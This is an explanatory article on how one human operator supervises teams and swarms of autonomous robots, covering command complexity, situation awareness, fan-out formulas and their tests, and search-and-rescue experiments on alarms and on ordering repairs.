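# Human operator control of teams of autonomous robots, before and during a mission

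## What the operator of a robot team controls, before and during a mission

One person, the operator, can direct many robots at once only if the robots do most of the work themselves. The operator decides where the robots should go, what they should look for and what rules they should use to divide the job, while software handles the flying or driving. Researchers have tried this with aircraft and ground vehicles, for uses ranging from searching collapsed buildings to military reconnaissance. Giving up control of each robot's movements lets the operator control a group. How worthwhile this tradeoff is depends on what the operator still controls and whether they can foresee what a command will do.

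The motive for having one operator control several robots is mostly a shortage of people. Wong and Seet, in *Workload, awareness and automation in multiple-robot supervision*, give the example of the MQ-9 Reaper, a large military drone that needs a pilot and a second person to run its payload. Crews also cost money, and some work in dangerous places. After the attacks of September 2001, fire chiefs at the disaster site wanted as few people there as possible. For small civil drones, however, American law restricts how many aircraft one person can control. According to *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating engineering and operations work, nobody without a waiver may fly, command or act as visual observer for more than one aircraft at a time. The limit is legal rather than technical, though it does reflect how much attention hands-on flying takes.

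### Before launch and after it

In supervisory control, an operator instructs machines that carry out tasks by themselves, watches them and steps in when necessary. The engineer Thomas Sheridan split the job into five roles. *Supervisory Control of Unmanned Vehicles* (Chen, Barnes and Harper-Sciarini, 2010), a review for the US Army Research Laboratory, lists them in their usual order. The operator plans a course of action before switching the automation on, instructs the machine, monitors it, intervenes if it goes wrong, and learns from the result to plan better next time.

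The operator plans the mission and gives most of the instructions before launch. For a search with drones, the operator might load a map, mark no-fly zones, decide what a drone should do if it loses radio contact, choose a search algorithm, and set its parameters, such as the confidence score the image software must reach before a drone reports a find. All of this is pre-mission programming. Once the drones are in the air, the operator watches them, approves requests such as one to descend for a closer look, corrects a drone that gets stuck, and replans if smoke blocks a street. An intervention is any command that changes what the robots do during the mission.

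Chen and colleagues note that how much an operator needs to monitor and intervene depends on the quality of the planning and instruction. Careless planning before take-off therefore creates extra work during the flight, when the operator has the least time for it. People are also poor at noticing that a plan is out of date. Chen and colleagues cite an experiment in which Muthard and Wickens introduced changes that should have made pilots revise their flight plans, and the pilots detected about 30% of them. In a study by Mumaw and colleagues, pilots noticed 1 of 32 unexpected changes in the mode of an automated aid. Each of these pilots had only one aircraft to think about, and nothing suggests that an operator with twenty would do better.

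### Teams and swarms

In a robot team, each robot has an explicit task or role. Kolling, Walker and colleagues (2015), in *Human Interaction with Robot Swarms*, describe such systems as having goals that the software represents explicitly, and plans for individual robots and for the group. The robots may ignore each other, as when each searches its own block, or they may cooperate. In a swarm, every robot follows local rules and reacts to its own state, its surroundings and its neighbours. Group behaviour such as flocking or spreading out emerges from these interactions and is not specified in advance. One swarm robot alone would probably achieve nothing useful. Writers sometimes use "team" and "swarm" interchangeably, as the first versions of an early classification of multi-robot systems did.

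Teams become harder to coordinate as they grow because robots must communicate to assign roles. Sycara and Lewis, in *Human Control Strategies for Multi-Robot Teams*, report that this communication makes role-based systems prohibitively slow when there are many robots. Subteams can still form and coordinate within a very large population, but the whole population cannot coordinate as one team. Swarms avoid this problem because they coordinate through local rules, which do not depend on the size of the group. However, Sycara and Lewis report that swarm behaviour is "baked in" at design time, which makes it difficult for people to influence or control at run time.

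Suppose a group of drones is searching for a missing child, and the operator hears that someone saw her near the canal. With a team, the operator can reassign three drones to the canal. A swarm that spreads out by keeping its members apart has no assignments to change, only a spacing rule that doesn't refer to particular places. Yet Kolling and colleagues want a person present because the operator may know things the robots cannot sense, such as this tip, may notice failings in their autonomy, and may change the goal partway through the mission.

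Kolling and colleagues sort the remedies into four kinds. The operator can switch the swarm to another algorithm, change a parameter of the current one, alter the environment (usually virtually, such as by placing a marker on the map that nearby robots react to), or steer a few leader robots whose movements spread to the rest. A virtual marker at the canal would probably work here, if the designers had programmed the robots to respond to markers.

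### One search, six forms of command

In this invented example, twenty drones have to search a district of a town for a missing car, and only the form of the command changes. The numbers are illustrative.

The operator could steer one drone at a time, using a joystick and a camera feed. This is the easiest kind of control to check, because the operator sees at once where the drone went and has to predict only a second or two ahead. But in a team of twenty, the other nineteen drones hover and run down their batteries while the operator steers.

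With waypoints, which are points on a map that a drone visits in order, the operator no longer has to steer by hand. Twenty drones with ten waypoints each need 200 in total. The operator can identify each one and check in the flight log afterwards whether the drone reached it. But it becomes harder to predict whether the 200 points together cover the district, whether two routes cross at the same height and time, and whether the batteries will last.

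The operator can instead draw a line around the district and let the software cut it into strips, assign them and plan the routes. This is still an observable target, which the operator can check later because a map of the ground the cameras covered will show any gaps. But the operator no longer decides, and may not know, which drone will be over which street in ten minutes. In *Process and performance in human-robot teams* (Lewis, Lee and colleagues, 2011), pairs of operators controlled 24 robots, either through waypoints or with automatic path planning. Automatic planning improved the system's performance, but measures of how the operators worked suggested that it may weaken their grasp of the situation.

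A play, as in team sports, is a named plan template that the operator calls and adjusts while the robots fill in the details. "Exits first" might send six drones to the roads out of the district and fourteen inward. The operator can still indicate the exits and check later whether six drones took up positions there. But the short name covers many decisions, and the operator has to predict which six drones will go on a given mission and what the others will do if one of the six fails.

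When the operator chooses an algorithm from a list, such as "disperse" or "random walk", the command no longer refers to places. Afterwards the operator can verify that the algorithm ran and see how much of the district the drones covered, but how the algorithm affects coverage depends on the layout of the buildings, the starting positions and the state of the radio links. Kolling and colleagues conclude that operators need to know what the different behaviours look like to select and switch between them properly.

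The last type of control is the algorithmic parameter, a value inside the robots' software that changes their behaviour indirectly. For example, each drone might weigh staying away from its neighbours against heading for unsearched ground. If the operator raises the first weight from 0.4 to 0.6, the drones will probably scatter sooner and overlap less, but they may also drift out of radio range of each other. The value 0.6 does not correspond to anything physical in the district. The operator can confirm the setting in the log, and the coverage map may show that the cameras covered 83% of the ground, but the operator cannot tell from a single flight whether 0.4 would have worked better. To know that in advance, the operator needs a model of how the drones interact, a simulator, or a lot of experience.

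A bad weight is also harder to find than a bad waypoint, because it looks like a good weight. Anyone who looks at the map before take-off can see a waypoint in the wrong street.

Steering is still not the safe choice, because an operator who steers knows exactly what one drone is doing but leaves most of the district unsearched. *GURU* describes the aim as moving the person from continuous piloting to setting intent and constraints, handling exceptions and authorizing actions, while the aircraft handle whatever has to happen fast. In each case, the question is how well the operator can still trace a command to its result.

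### Command complexity

Sycara and Lewis define command complexity as how the operator's effort grows with *n*, the number of robots. The idea comes from computer science, where an algorithm's complexity is how its running time grows with the size of its input.

Drawing a search area on a map takes the same effort for five drones as for five hundred, which is written O(1). Setting waypoints for independent robots takes the same attention for each one, so if one robot needs *c* minutes, *n* robots need *cn*. This effort is proportional to the number of robots, or O(*n*), and a second operator can share it by taking half of the robots.

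The third example is two robots pushing a box. One robot pushes its corner and the box begins to turn. The operator has to make the other robot push the other corner to straighten the path, after which the first robot needs attention again. Every correction creates the next one. Sycara and Lewis write this as O(>*n*), effort that grows faster than in proportion to the number of robots, and their example for aircraft is lining up the waypoints of several of them for a synchronised attack. They give no formula, since the effort depends on the task and can be arbitrarily large. Counting pairs gives a feel for the scale. If any two robots can get in each other's way, *n* robots make

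*n*(*n* − 1)/2

pairs, which comes to 190 for twenty robots and 780 for forty. Sycara and Lewis regard this kind of control as extremely difficult even with few robots, and concentrate on the other two.

Most missions combine tasks of different complexity. The operator of the twenty drones draws the district once, which is an O(1) task. Then the drones begin to report parked cars, and somebody has to look at each picture. Sycara and Lewis class approving targets and identifying victims as O(*n*) tasks, so a single O(1) command can produce a queue of work half an hour later. For O(*n*) tasks, the obvious question is how many robots one user can operate, which Olsen and Wood call fan-out in *Fan-out*. Even with a swarm, the work can grow. Kolling and colleagues point out that an operator who splits a swarm into *k* groups has O(*k*) work at best, and more if the groups interfere with each other.

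The scheme is useful, but it measures how many commands the operator gives, not how much thought they take. Drawing a line around a district and changing a weight from 0.4 to 0.6 are both O(1), though most people could do only the first correctly after a minute's explanation. Sycara and Lewis themselves call the relation between the number of robots and mental demand hypothesised, and Kolling and colleagues accept that the difficulty of controlling a swarm also depends on communication, the method of control, and how well the operator can tell what state the swarm is in.

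### What supervision asks of a person

Four concepts from the study of human performance come up in nearly all of this research.

Situation awareness, in Mica Endsley's standard definition, has three levels: perceiving what is there, understanding what it means, and anticipating what comes next. An operator may see that drone 12 has stopped (perception), realise that it has lost its link (comprehension), and expect a gap in coverage near the river (projection). Wong and Seet, drawing on a framework by Drury and colleagues, add that the supervisor needs to know where the robots are, what they are doing, and how the mission as a whole is going. Barnes, Chen and colleagues (2016) stress in *Human-Agent Teaming For Effective Multirobot Management* that when a software agent helps to manage the robots, the operator must also be aware of the agent's intent, its reasoning and the outcomes it predicts.

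Even the first level fails easily. Chen and colleagues describe an experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues in which people watched video from one aerial and one ground vehicle. Occasionally, the map icon of a target they had already found moved. Participants noticed few of these changes, and fewest when the move coincided with the ground vehicle stopping and its status bar flashing. With larger fleets, the information also tends to be scattered across displays. *FleetScape* (2026), which presents a mixed-reality table for supervising drones, describes many existing interfaces as a patchwork of camera feeds, telemetry panels and flat maps that the operator has to combine mentally.

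Workload is the demand that a task places on a person's limited mental and physical capacity. Wong and Seet say that researchers have not agreed on a definition of mental workload, and offer "the degree of being busy" as a simple one. Overloaded operators let their performance slip, settle for the first plan that looks good enough, or drop parts of the job, sometimes important ones. The number of robots typically affects workload more than any other factor that raises it.

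*Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (2026) measured situation awareness and workload with two common questionnaires, the Situation Awareness Rating Technique and the NASA Task Load Index. Adding touch signals to a visual display, or replacing the display with them, raised awareness without raising workload. Both questionnaires rely on self-report, which is a particular weakness for measuring awareness because someone who missed a stopped drone will not report having missed it.

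Trust in automation, for Chen and colleagues, is better understood as calibration. An operator should overrule the machine only when the operator's own decision is more likely to be right:

intervene if P(own decision correct) > P(automated decision correct)

People are bad at judging how much to rely on automation. They may rely on it too much (misuse) or too little (disuse), and small details can determine which. In experiments by Dzindolet and colleagues, participants who decided before seeing the machine's answer tended to stick with their own, even when it was worse. Participants who saw the machine's answer together with the picture relied on it too heavily. Wickens and Dixon pooled earlier studies and found that aids less than about 70% reliable were worse than no aid.

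The right-hand side of the inequality is especially hard to judge for swarms, because a person watching a swarm may not be able to tell whether it is doing well. *Human-Swarm Partnerships* (Steane, Oakes and colleagues, 2023) cites an argument by Nam and colleagues that people judge a swarm by its physical characteristics and not by its performance. An operator could then intervene unnecessarily when a gust of wind makes the formation look ragged.

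Levels of automation describe who decides and who acts. The scale that Chen and colleagues reproduce has ten levels. At level 1 the person does everything. At level 5 the computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it does so unless the person vetoes it within a set time. At level 10 it ignores the person. Much of the research compares two approaches from the middle of the scale, management by consent (the computer acts only with approval) and management by exception (it acts unless stopped).

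The results do not show whether management by consent or management by exception is better. In 2002, Ruff and colleagues tested people with one, two or four simulated aircraft and found that consent gave the most efficient missions and the best situation awareness, but added workload when the aid was only 95% reliable and people double-checked it. In a similar comparison by the same group in 2004, consent had no performance advantage. Management by exception raised perceived workload under time pressure, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. Participants in the second study hardly used the aid, so it is weak evidence against either arrangement.

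A single level of automation also describes a robot group poorly. Kolling and colleagues place human-swarm systems at level 7 or above, where the machine acts first and informs the person afterwards. That may be true of how the robots avoid each other, but the same operator may want to approve every decision to report a find.

### Where the surveys find the evidence thin

Chen and colleagues cover supervision of aerial vehicles, ground vehicles and mixtures of the two, and the displays and planning tools that might help. Much of their evidence comes from cockpits, air traffic control and simulated missions with a handful of vehicles. Two of the three later extended the subject to intelligent agents that assist the operator, differences between individual operators, and how people keep the authority to decide. Michael Lewis's review of human interaction with multiple remote robots covers remote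 supervision and its measures. Kolling (2017), in *human swarm interaction overview*, credits the diagram of command complexity to that review.

There is much less evidence on swarms. When Kolling and colleagues wrote, most robot swarms had run only in laboratories or simulations. They found several systems that let an operator set parameters but no user studies of people doing so, and noted that researchers had hardly investigated whether people can learn to understand how a swarm behaves over time. This question is central to having operators control swarms by choosing algorithms or setting parameters.

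Eight years later Steane and colleagues searched for work on human-swarm partnerships with drones, found 143 articles and kept 55, which they sorted into five themes: ways of interacting, interface design, management, monitoring of the operator, and trust. They found very little guidance for designers and judged the research to be "largely in its infancy". Their search required some variant of "human swarm" together with a word for drone, so it will have missed studies of multi-robot supervision that use other labels, and there is probably somewhat more research than their count suggests. Oddly, five of the eleven articles on how people and swarms might interact dealt with gestures, although Steane and colleagues expect surveillance and search missions to rely on ordinary computer interfaces.

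Sycara (2016) told a conference that robotic teams, too, lacked validated schemes for human control. Miller, Adams and colleagues (2021), in *Human Factors Issues and Challenges In Research on ‘Many-Agent’ Control Applications*, call human control of groups of fifty or more "novel and understudied", particularly outside the laboratory. Many organisations were already rushing to deploy such groups at the time, for uses from parcel delivery to combat.

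## How many independent robots one person can serve

Fan-out is the number of robots one operator can supervise at a required level of performance. When each robot works by itself and returns to the operator whenever it needs a new instruction, every additional robot takes up a little more of the operator's time, until none is left. The aim of estimating fan-out is to find this limit before anyone builds the team.

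### Two durations and a formula

*Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* (Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues, 2005) defines neglect time as the average time an operator can ignore a robot before its performance drops below a chosen threshold. Interaction time is how long the operator must then attend to the robot to bring it back to its best performance. This includes finding out what the robot is doing, deciding what to tell it, and giving the command.

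While one robot runs unattended, the operator can serve others. The number of others is the number of interactions that fit into one neglect time, and counting the first robot as well gives

fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

If a robot can run alone for 60 seconds and each interaction takes 15 seconds, the operator can serve four other robots in the meantime, so fan-out is 60/15 + 1 = 5. The operator serves robot A for the first 15 seconds, then B, C, D and E for 15 seconds each. The work on E ends at 75 seconds, when A has been alone for 60 seconds and needs attention again. A sixth robot would make A wait 15 seconds in every round.

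Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, reach the same result from the share of the operator's attention that each robot takes. In this example, each robot takes 15 seconds out of every 75, or 20%, so five robots take all of that attention. A robot under joystick control has almost no neglect time and takes nearly 100%, so one person can drive only one.

Making robots that can run alone for longer does not always help the operator. Olsen and Goodrich imagine a robot that accepts its instructions in formal logic. It might work unattended for a long time, but writing the instructions could take so long that the operator would be worse off. Olsen and Goodrich also count reprogramming a robot as a form of interaction. A measurement that starts at launch leaves out any such work done beforehand, so an operator who spends two hours preparing for a half-hour flight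 can still have an excellent fan-out.

### The maze experiment

Crandall and Cummings (2007), in *Identifying Predictive Metrics for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, compared the formula's predictions with people's performance. Twelve participants, ten of them students, directed teams of two, four, six and eight simulated robots in an unfamiliar maze. They had eight minutes to bring out as many objects as possible before the maze "blew up", destroying any robots still inside. The score was the number of objects collected minus the number of robots lost.

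To fetch an object, the participant dragged a robot's goal icon to a point on the map, and the robot planned its own route there. When the robot arrived, the participant had to find a city on a map of the United States, a stand-in for identifying something in a video image. The participant then had to order the robot to leave. Participants could command only one robot at a time, but a warning appeared beside a robot's button when it had reached its goal, found an object or should leave. The robots' map showed six objects at the start and two more each minute, 22 in all.

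These commands all referred to observable targets. The researchers had fixed one algorithmic parameter in advance, a penalty that determined how readily a robot explored unknown passages instead of following a known route. The penalty was low for robots looking for an object and higher for robots carrying one out. Participants sometimes found the resulting routes frustrating but could redraw them by hand.

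After training and a practice session, each participant did one session with each team size and then repeated two of them. This gave 18 sessions per team size, except that one six-robot session was lost to a technical problem.

Teams of two robots collected just under eight objects on average. The number rose with team size up to six robots, then levelled off at about three more than teams of two collected. Teams of six and eight lost more robots than teams of two and four. Teams of four to six did best when both objects collected and robots lost were considered, though Crandall and Cummings point out that the best size depends on how much a robot is worth compared with an object.

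Each robot contributed less as the team grew, from almost four objects in a team of two to roughly 1.8 in a team of six and 1.4 in a team of eight, but there was no sudden collapse at any team size. Not all of this decline was due to the operators. Larger teams fetched more objects from deep in the maze, which took longer, and at the start of a session a team of eight had only six known objects to go after. Olsen and Goodrich call this second problem task saturation, meaning that more robots would not help with the task even if the operator could handle them. The team size at which performance levels off therefore depends on the task. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) reports that Olsen and Wood found a plateau at about eight robots in their search task, and that some other tasks have no plateau.

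The maze result needed repeating because the experiment had only twelve participants and two papers on it report different p-values for the overall effect of team size on objects collected. The journal article gives p < 0.001, while *Developing Performance Metrics for the Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots* (Crandall and Cummings, 2007), a conference paper, gives p = 0.06. A later study with 64 participants settles the matter fairly well. *A Predictive Model for Human-Unmanned Vehicle Systems* (Crandall, Cummings and Nehme) reports that the number of objects collected rose with each increase in team size up to six and did not differ significantly between six and eight. Losses also rose with team size, as in the earlier experiment.

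The larger study also gave some participants help. One aid suggested cities on the map and was right 70–75% of the time. The other let an idle robot choose its own next goal unless the operator overruled it within 15 seconds. Participants with both aids collected significantly more objects than those with neither, and the gain was largest in the bigger teams. Losses did not change significantly.

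### Time spent waiting

In the basic formula, a robot either works alone or has the operator's attention. Many robots in the maze were doing neither, because they had reached their goals and were standing still.

The conference paper distinguishes three kinds of waiting, using categories from earlier work at the same laboratory. A robot may wait during an interaction, while the operator works out what to do with it. It may wait in a queue, when the operator knows it needs help but is busy with another robot. Or it may wait because the operator has lost situation awareness and does not realise it has stopped. The operator can notice the first two kinds but not the third, at least until it is over.

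The two kinds of wait need different fixes. An alarm can shorten a wait that the operator has not noticed, but it doesn't help a robot in the queue, whose wait shortens only if the operator works faster or has fewer robots. (Later experiments had search-and-rescue robots queue their own requests for help.) The two kinds look the same in a log of robot movements, and Crandall and Cummings measured them together.

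They credit Cummings and Mitchell with a version of the formula that includes these waits:

fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

If each robot in the earlier example also waits 15 seconds for attention, the result is 60/(15 + 15) + 1 = 3 instead of 5.

For the maze, Crandall and Cummings estimated interaction time from mouse activity, including about 1.7 seconds for choosing the next robot. Neglect time ran from the end of an interaction until the robot reached its goal or the operator came back to it. Waiting time ran from the robot's arrival at its goal until the operator attended to it. The first three columns of times in this table are their averages in seconds, and the last two columns are the formulas' results for those averages.

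| Robots in the team | Interaction time | Neglect time | Waiting time | Basic fan-out | Fan-out with waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18.2 | 22.3 | 8.7 | 2.2 | 1.8 |
| 4 | 16.9 | 36.6 | 26.9 | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| 6 | 15.8 | 44.7 | 45.0 | 3.8 | 1.7 |
| 8 | 15.7 | 52.2 | 67.6 | 4.3 | 1.6 |

(Crandall and Cummings report 2.45 for the basic formula with two robots, which does not match their own averages.)

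The basic formula gives a different answer for each team size tested. A designer who tested two robots would conclude that the limit is about two, and one who tested eight would conclude that it is four. The version that includes waiting times gives much more consistent answers, but they are wrong, since the best teams had four to six robots.

One likely reason is that it counts robots' waiting time as time taken from the operator. A robot in a queue takes none of the operator's time, and the queue is long because the team is large. In teams of eight, each robot spent half of its time waiting. The average cycle lasted about 136 seconds, and eight interactions filled about 126 seconds. The operator was therefore busy about 93% of the time, and a ninth robot would mostly have made the queue longer.

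Crandall and Cummings tried two more methods. The first, counting how many robots were active at once, gave a reasonable estimate of about four from teams of eight, but it cannot work with small teams because the count cannot exceed the team size. The second, based on how well robots performed with and without attention, predicted three robots from most team sizes and five from teams of six. They then built a simulation that used the whole range of recorded interactions and operator choices instead of averages. Its predictions followed the observed trends but were slightly pessimistic, and they became less accurate for team sizes further from the one used to build it.

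### What the formula takes for granted

Neglect time depends partly on how the operator behaves. In the table, it more than doubles between teams of two and teams of eight, although the robots were identical. Participants with two robots had time to reroute them whenever they seemed to behave oddly, while participants with eight left them alone. The robots in larger teams also had further to travel.

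Olsen and Wood first measured neglect time without any user, by putting a simulated robot in a random place with a random goal and timing how long it made progress. The results were too high because real users saw dead ends coming and redirected the robot early. They also gave it shorter journeys because they did not trust it to sort out small problems.

The performance threshold is also a choice. In a simulated navigation task with 40 participants, Crandall and colleagues found that robots following a series of waypoints were still working at about 40% of capacity after 30 seconds of neglect, while robots that took one instruction per junction had dropped to zero or close to it. Setting the threshold at 30% of capacity instead of 60% gives the waypoint robots a longer neglect time and probably a larger fan-out. Olsen and Goodrich note that slowing a robot down also raises its neglect time,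 because it takes longer to reach the next obstacle, but the robot does less work.

Nor do all robots make equal demands. For mixed teams, the 2005 paper replaces the formula with a condition that every robot *j* must meet:

neglect time of *j* ≥ sum of the interaction times of all the other robots

If one of the five robots in the first example is replaced with a model that can run alone for only 40 seconds, the team is not feasible, because the other four need 60 seconds of attention between them. The average neglect time is still 56 seconds. Identical robots can also cause trouble, because a robot with an average neglect time of 60 seconds will sometimes need help after 20. If two need help at the same moment, one has to wait. Crandall and Cummings suspect that relying on averages is one reason their performance-based method predicted too small a team.

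It is hard to guarantee that robots' tasks are independent. Another part of the 2005 study used neglect and interaction times measured with 13 people to predict how long 24 others would take to complete tasks with teams of three robots. The predictions were close in simple environments, but in complex environments with the less autonomous robots, people finished much sooner than predicted. Any robot could collect any goal, so they had stationed the robots in different areas and moved whichever one had a goal nearby, ignoring the rest. This link between the robots' tasks helped the operator, whereas the link between two robots pushing one box creates extra work. The formula also fails for some swarms, because they do better if the operator waits before giving the next command, a property called neglect benevolence.

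Finally, the formula holds only if the operator works at a constant speed. Olsen and Wood expected interaction time to grow with the team, since the operator has more robots to choose from and more situations to recall. In the maze it fell slightly, but participants got worse at choosing which robot to serve. Crandall and Cummings used a simulation to estimate which robot the operator should have served next, and participants picked it less often as teams grew. Participants also differed a good deal from one another. Those who found cities faster tended to score higher, with a correlation of about −0.7 between search time and score. In *How many Robots is too many?*, a review of 35 studies of one person controlling several robots, Rey-Becerra and Wischniewski list the effect of individual operator characteristics among the subjects for future research.

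### Why the largest manageable team may do less

Fan-out is an upper limit on team size, and even a perfect estimate of it would not be a recommendation. In a team at that limit, every robot falls to the lowest acceptable performance before the operator gets back to it. With three robots instead of five in the first example, the operator could return to each one after 30 seconds and keep its performance well above the threshold.

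In *Beyond Robot Fan-Out*, Whetten, Goodrich and Guo simulated this tradeoff. Each robot needed attention for a tenth of the time, which gives a fan-out of ten. Its performance rose steadily while the operator attended to it and fell steadily afterwards. The team's total performance was highest when half of the operator's capacity was free, which here means five robots. In another simulation, two operators with five robots each outperformed one operator with ten, even after a 20% penalty for the time they spent communicating. The 50% figure depends on the simulation's settings, as Whetten and colleagues acknowledge, and real operators do not return to a robot at exactly the right moment. But the argument holds as long as extra attention is, at some point, worth more than another neglected robot.

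Their experiment with people is less convincing. Participants searched simulated buildings for bombs, alone or in pairs. Those in pairs controlled 2.19 robots each at a time, compared with 3.47 for those working alone, and Whetten and colleagues concluded that fan-out can fall without performance falling. However, people in pairs found 3.56 bombs each, while people working alone found 5. This difference was not statistically significant, but only eight people worked alone, so the experiment could easily have missed a real difference. The evidence that people in pairs had spare capacity is better. In a harder version with mines as well as bombs, they answered 42% more questions from a simulated commander than people working alone and reported less mental effort.

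### One command for several robots

*Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) splits neglect time into how long the robot can actually manage alone and how long the operator thinks it can. The robot's ability sets an upper bound, the potential fan-out. The actual fan-out falls further below that bound as the operator's estimate diverges from the robot's real ability.

Suppose again that a drone can search alone for 60 seconds and an interaction takes 15. By the basic formula, an operator who checks on it after 30 seconds has a fan-out of 3 instead of 5. If another operator leaves it for 90 seconds, it does nothing useful for the last 30. Software that let the drone search alone for 90 seconds would solve the second operator's problem but would not help the first, who would still check after 30 seconds.

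Perkins and colleagues tested the new model in a user study and found it more accurate than the two most common older ones, both of which overestimated fan-out. *Investigating the Role of Uncertainty in Scalability of Human Multi-Robot Teams* (2025) reports a second test in a different task, with varying environments and robot behaviours, in which the new model again did better. In the maze, by contrast, the basic formula had mostly given a number below the best team size. These findings do not necessarily conflict, because the results depend on whether one measures neglect time with or without an operator, and on whether fan-out means the number of robots a person keeps busy or the team size with the best score.

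All of these models assume that the operator deals with robots one at a time. Many interfaces let the operator give several robots the same order at once, and *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023), a paper on a military swarm system, notes that this cuts the interaction time per robot and so raises fan-out. If each 15-second command goes to a group of five robots, the basic formula gives 60/15 + 1 = 5 groups, or 25 robots. Dividing the 15 seconds among the five robots gives 60/3 + 1 = 21 robots, which is too low under these assumptions because the "+ 1" should count a whole group, not a single robot. Neither figure allows for one robot getting stuck while the other four carry on.

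In a University of West Florida dissertation, *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams*, Perkins (2025) extended the split model to group commands and described the result as the first predictive model for them. Over three successive experiments, Perkins compared the model's predictions with the fan-out that people achieved. The model was significantly more accurate than the older models, and it also worked for group commands, where the older ones failed. Perkins both developed and tested the model, so a trial by another laboratory would be useful.

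Perkins found that operators need group commands to control large numbers of robots, but that when they use them, they see less of what each robot is doing and are less able to direct it. An operator with 25 drones in five groups can send a whole group to a canal with one command, but may not notice if one of the drones never arrives.

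## Search-and-rescue robots: directing the operator's attention

An operator who cannot watch every robot may be able to rely on robots to signal when they need help. Researchers at the University of Pittsburgh and Carnegie Mellon University tested this in a series of experiments in which people searched a simulated disaster site for victims. The robots' requests form a queue, and a designer can try to choose which one the operator handles next. In other experiments in the series, two operators shared 24 robots, or software planned the routes.

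### The simulator and the operator's tasks

The simulator, USARSim, runs on a commercial game engine and simulates the robots' camera pictures, sensors and movements. The usual site was an office building full of chairs and desks. A second program, MrCS, provided the operator's screen. It had a row of small camera pictures, one per robot, a larger picture from the robot the operator selected, controls for driving that robot by hand, and a map that filled in as the robots explored.

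Depending on the experiment, the operator set waypoints on the map, drove stuck robots free, and marked victims. Marking a victim takes several steps, which Lewis, Chien and colleagues describe in *Task Switching and Single vs. Multiple Alarms for Supervisory Control*. The operator notices a victim in one of the small pictures, selects that robot, and finds it on the map by its colour or number. The operator then works out which way the camera is facing, sometimes by driving the robot a little and watching its icon move. After that, the operator can estimate where the victim is and check that the map does not already show the same one.

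The researchers used the time from selecting the robot to marking the victim as a rough measure of situation awareness. An operator who already knows where the robot is and which way it faces has much less to do before marking the victim.

### Four, eight and twelve robots

In *Scaling effects in multi-robot control*, Velagapudi, Scerri and colleagues (2008) gave people four, eight or twelve robots to control. Performance improved from four robots to eight but got worse from eight to twelve, while workload rose at each step. In the maze experiments, the number of objects collected had only levelled off.

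In *How Search and its Subtasks Scale in N Robots*, Lee, Velagapudi and colleagues (2009) separated exploring from looking for victims to find out which part of the job caused the trouble. In one condition participants only explored, and in another they only looked for victims while the robots followed fixed paths. Wang, Lewis and Chien summarise the results in *Teams Organization and Performance Analysis in Autonomous Human-Robot Teams*. People who only explored covered about as much ground as people who did the whole job, and reported similar workload. With twelve robots, people who only looked for victims found twice as many as those doing the whole job, with much less workload. Setting routes evidently wore the operators out, and *Choosing autonomy modes for multirobot search* (Wang, Hsu and colleagues, 2010) concluded that navigation was the best candidate for automation.

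### Robots that ask for help

When navigation is automated, the operator still has to rescue robots that fail. *Effects of Alarms on Control of Robot Teams* (Chien, Wang and colleagues, 2011) compared three ways for operators to find out about failures. Thirty people searched for 15 minutes with each method, using six robots that followed preset routes and failed at preset points.

The first condition had no alarms, so operators had to spot a stalled robot on the map or in its camera picture. In the second, a panel listed every robot, with a green tile for a working robot and a yellow one for a robot in trouble. In the third, the panel showed only the failed robot that had waited longest. The next one appeared once the operator had repaired that robot or written it off with a "Dead" button.

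All the failures were equally hard to repair, so the order of repairs should not have mattered. The full list and the single request should therefore have worked equally well, if a machine can direct an operator's attention to a particular robot without making the operator less efficient. Lewis and colleagues call this condition the attention scheduling hypothesis.

The alarms made no significant difference to area searched (p = .490), victims found (p = .592) or workload (p = .121) across the three conditions. Here p is the probability of a difference at least this large if the conditions were equivalent, and a difference is usually called significant when p is below .05.

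The full list did make operators respond sooner. Over a session, failed robots waited a total of 933 seconds for the operator to select them, compared with 1,210 seconds without alarms (p = .021). Victims in view of a camera waited a total of 1,303 seconds, compared with 1,559 without alarms (p = .025) and 1,548 with single requests (p = .041). With single requests, victims therefore waited about as long as without alarms, and failed robots waited 1,120 seconds, which was not significantly different from either of the other conditions. With so many comparisons, p-values of .02 to .04 are only moderate evidence. Lewis and colleagues also give conflicting results for the time from selection to marking. Their text reports the full list as slowest, at 17.6 seconds compared with 14.9 without alarms, but their summary table lists it as faster.

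### Shortest repair first

If repairs take different amounts of time, their order matters, so a machine can help order them as well as announce them. Suppose three robots fail at the same time. Robot A has lost its position on the map and needs 90 seconds of the operator's time, B has sluggish controls and needs 45, and C is stuck against a desk and needs 15.

If the operator repairs them in the order A, B, C, then A waits 0 seconds, B waits 90 and C waits 135, a total of 225. In the order C, B, A, the waits are 0, 15 and 60 seconds, a total of 75. The operator works for 150 seconds either way. But the first repair delays two robots and the second delays one, so

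total waiting = 2 × first repair + second repair

and the total is smallest when the shortest repairs come first. After one minute, the operator who started with C has two robots back at work, while the operator who started with A has none. The drawback is that if short failures keep arriving, A may never get its turn.

*Scheduling Operator Attention for Multi-Robot Control* (Chien, Lewis and colleagues, 2012) tested shortest-repair-first order with 30 people and eight robots. The robots had four kinds of failure. In a pretest with ten people, stuck robots and frozen cameras were the quickest to repair, followed by delayed controls and then lost map positions. One display listed all the failures, one showed the oldest request, and one showed the request with the shortest expected repair. If directing attention has no drawbacks, the shortest-first display should work best, unless people with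 the full list already choose the shortest repairs. Sycara (2016), in *Robust Human Interaction with Robotic Swarms*, reports that people with the full list did not choose the shortest repairs.

The number of victims found again did not differ (p = .896). The other averages, as Lewis and colleagues give them, were as follows.

| Average per session | Full list | Oldest first | Shortest first | Pairwise comparisons |
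|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures repaired | 17.8 | 15.7 | 17 | full list and oldest first, p = .003; shortest and oldest first, p = .057 |
| Seconds from selecting robots to marking victims | 389 | 583 | 478 | full list and oldest first, p = .002; full list and shortest first, p = .061 |
| False victim marks | 1.13 | 2 | 1.2 | full list and oldest first, p = .030; shortest and oldest first, p = .012 |
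| Victims that passed a camera unmarked | 15 | 11 | 13 | full list and oldest first, p < .001; full list and shortest first, p = .006; shortest and oldest first, p = .003 |

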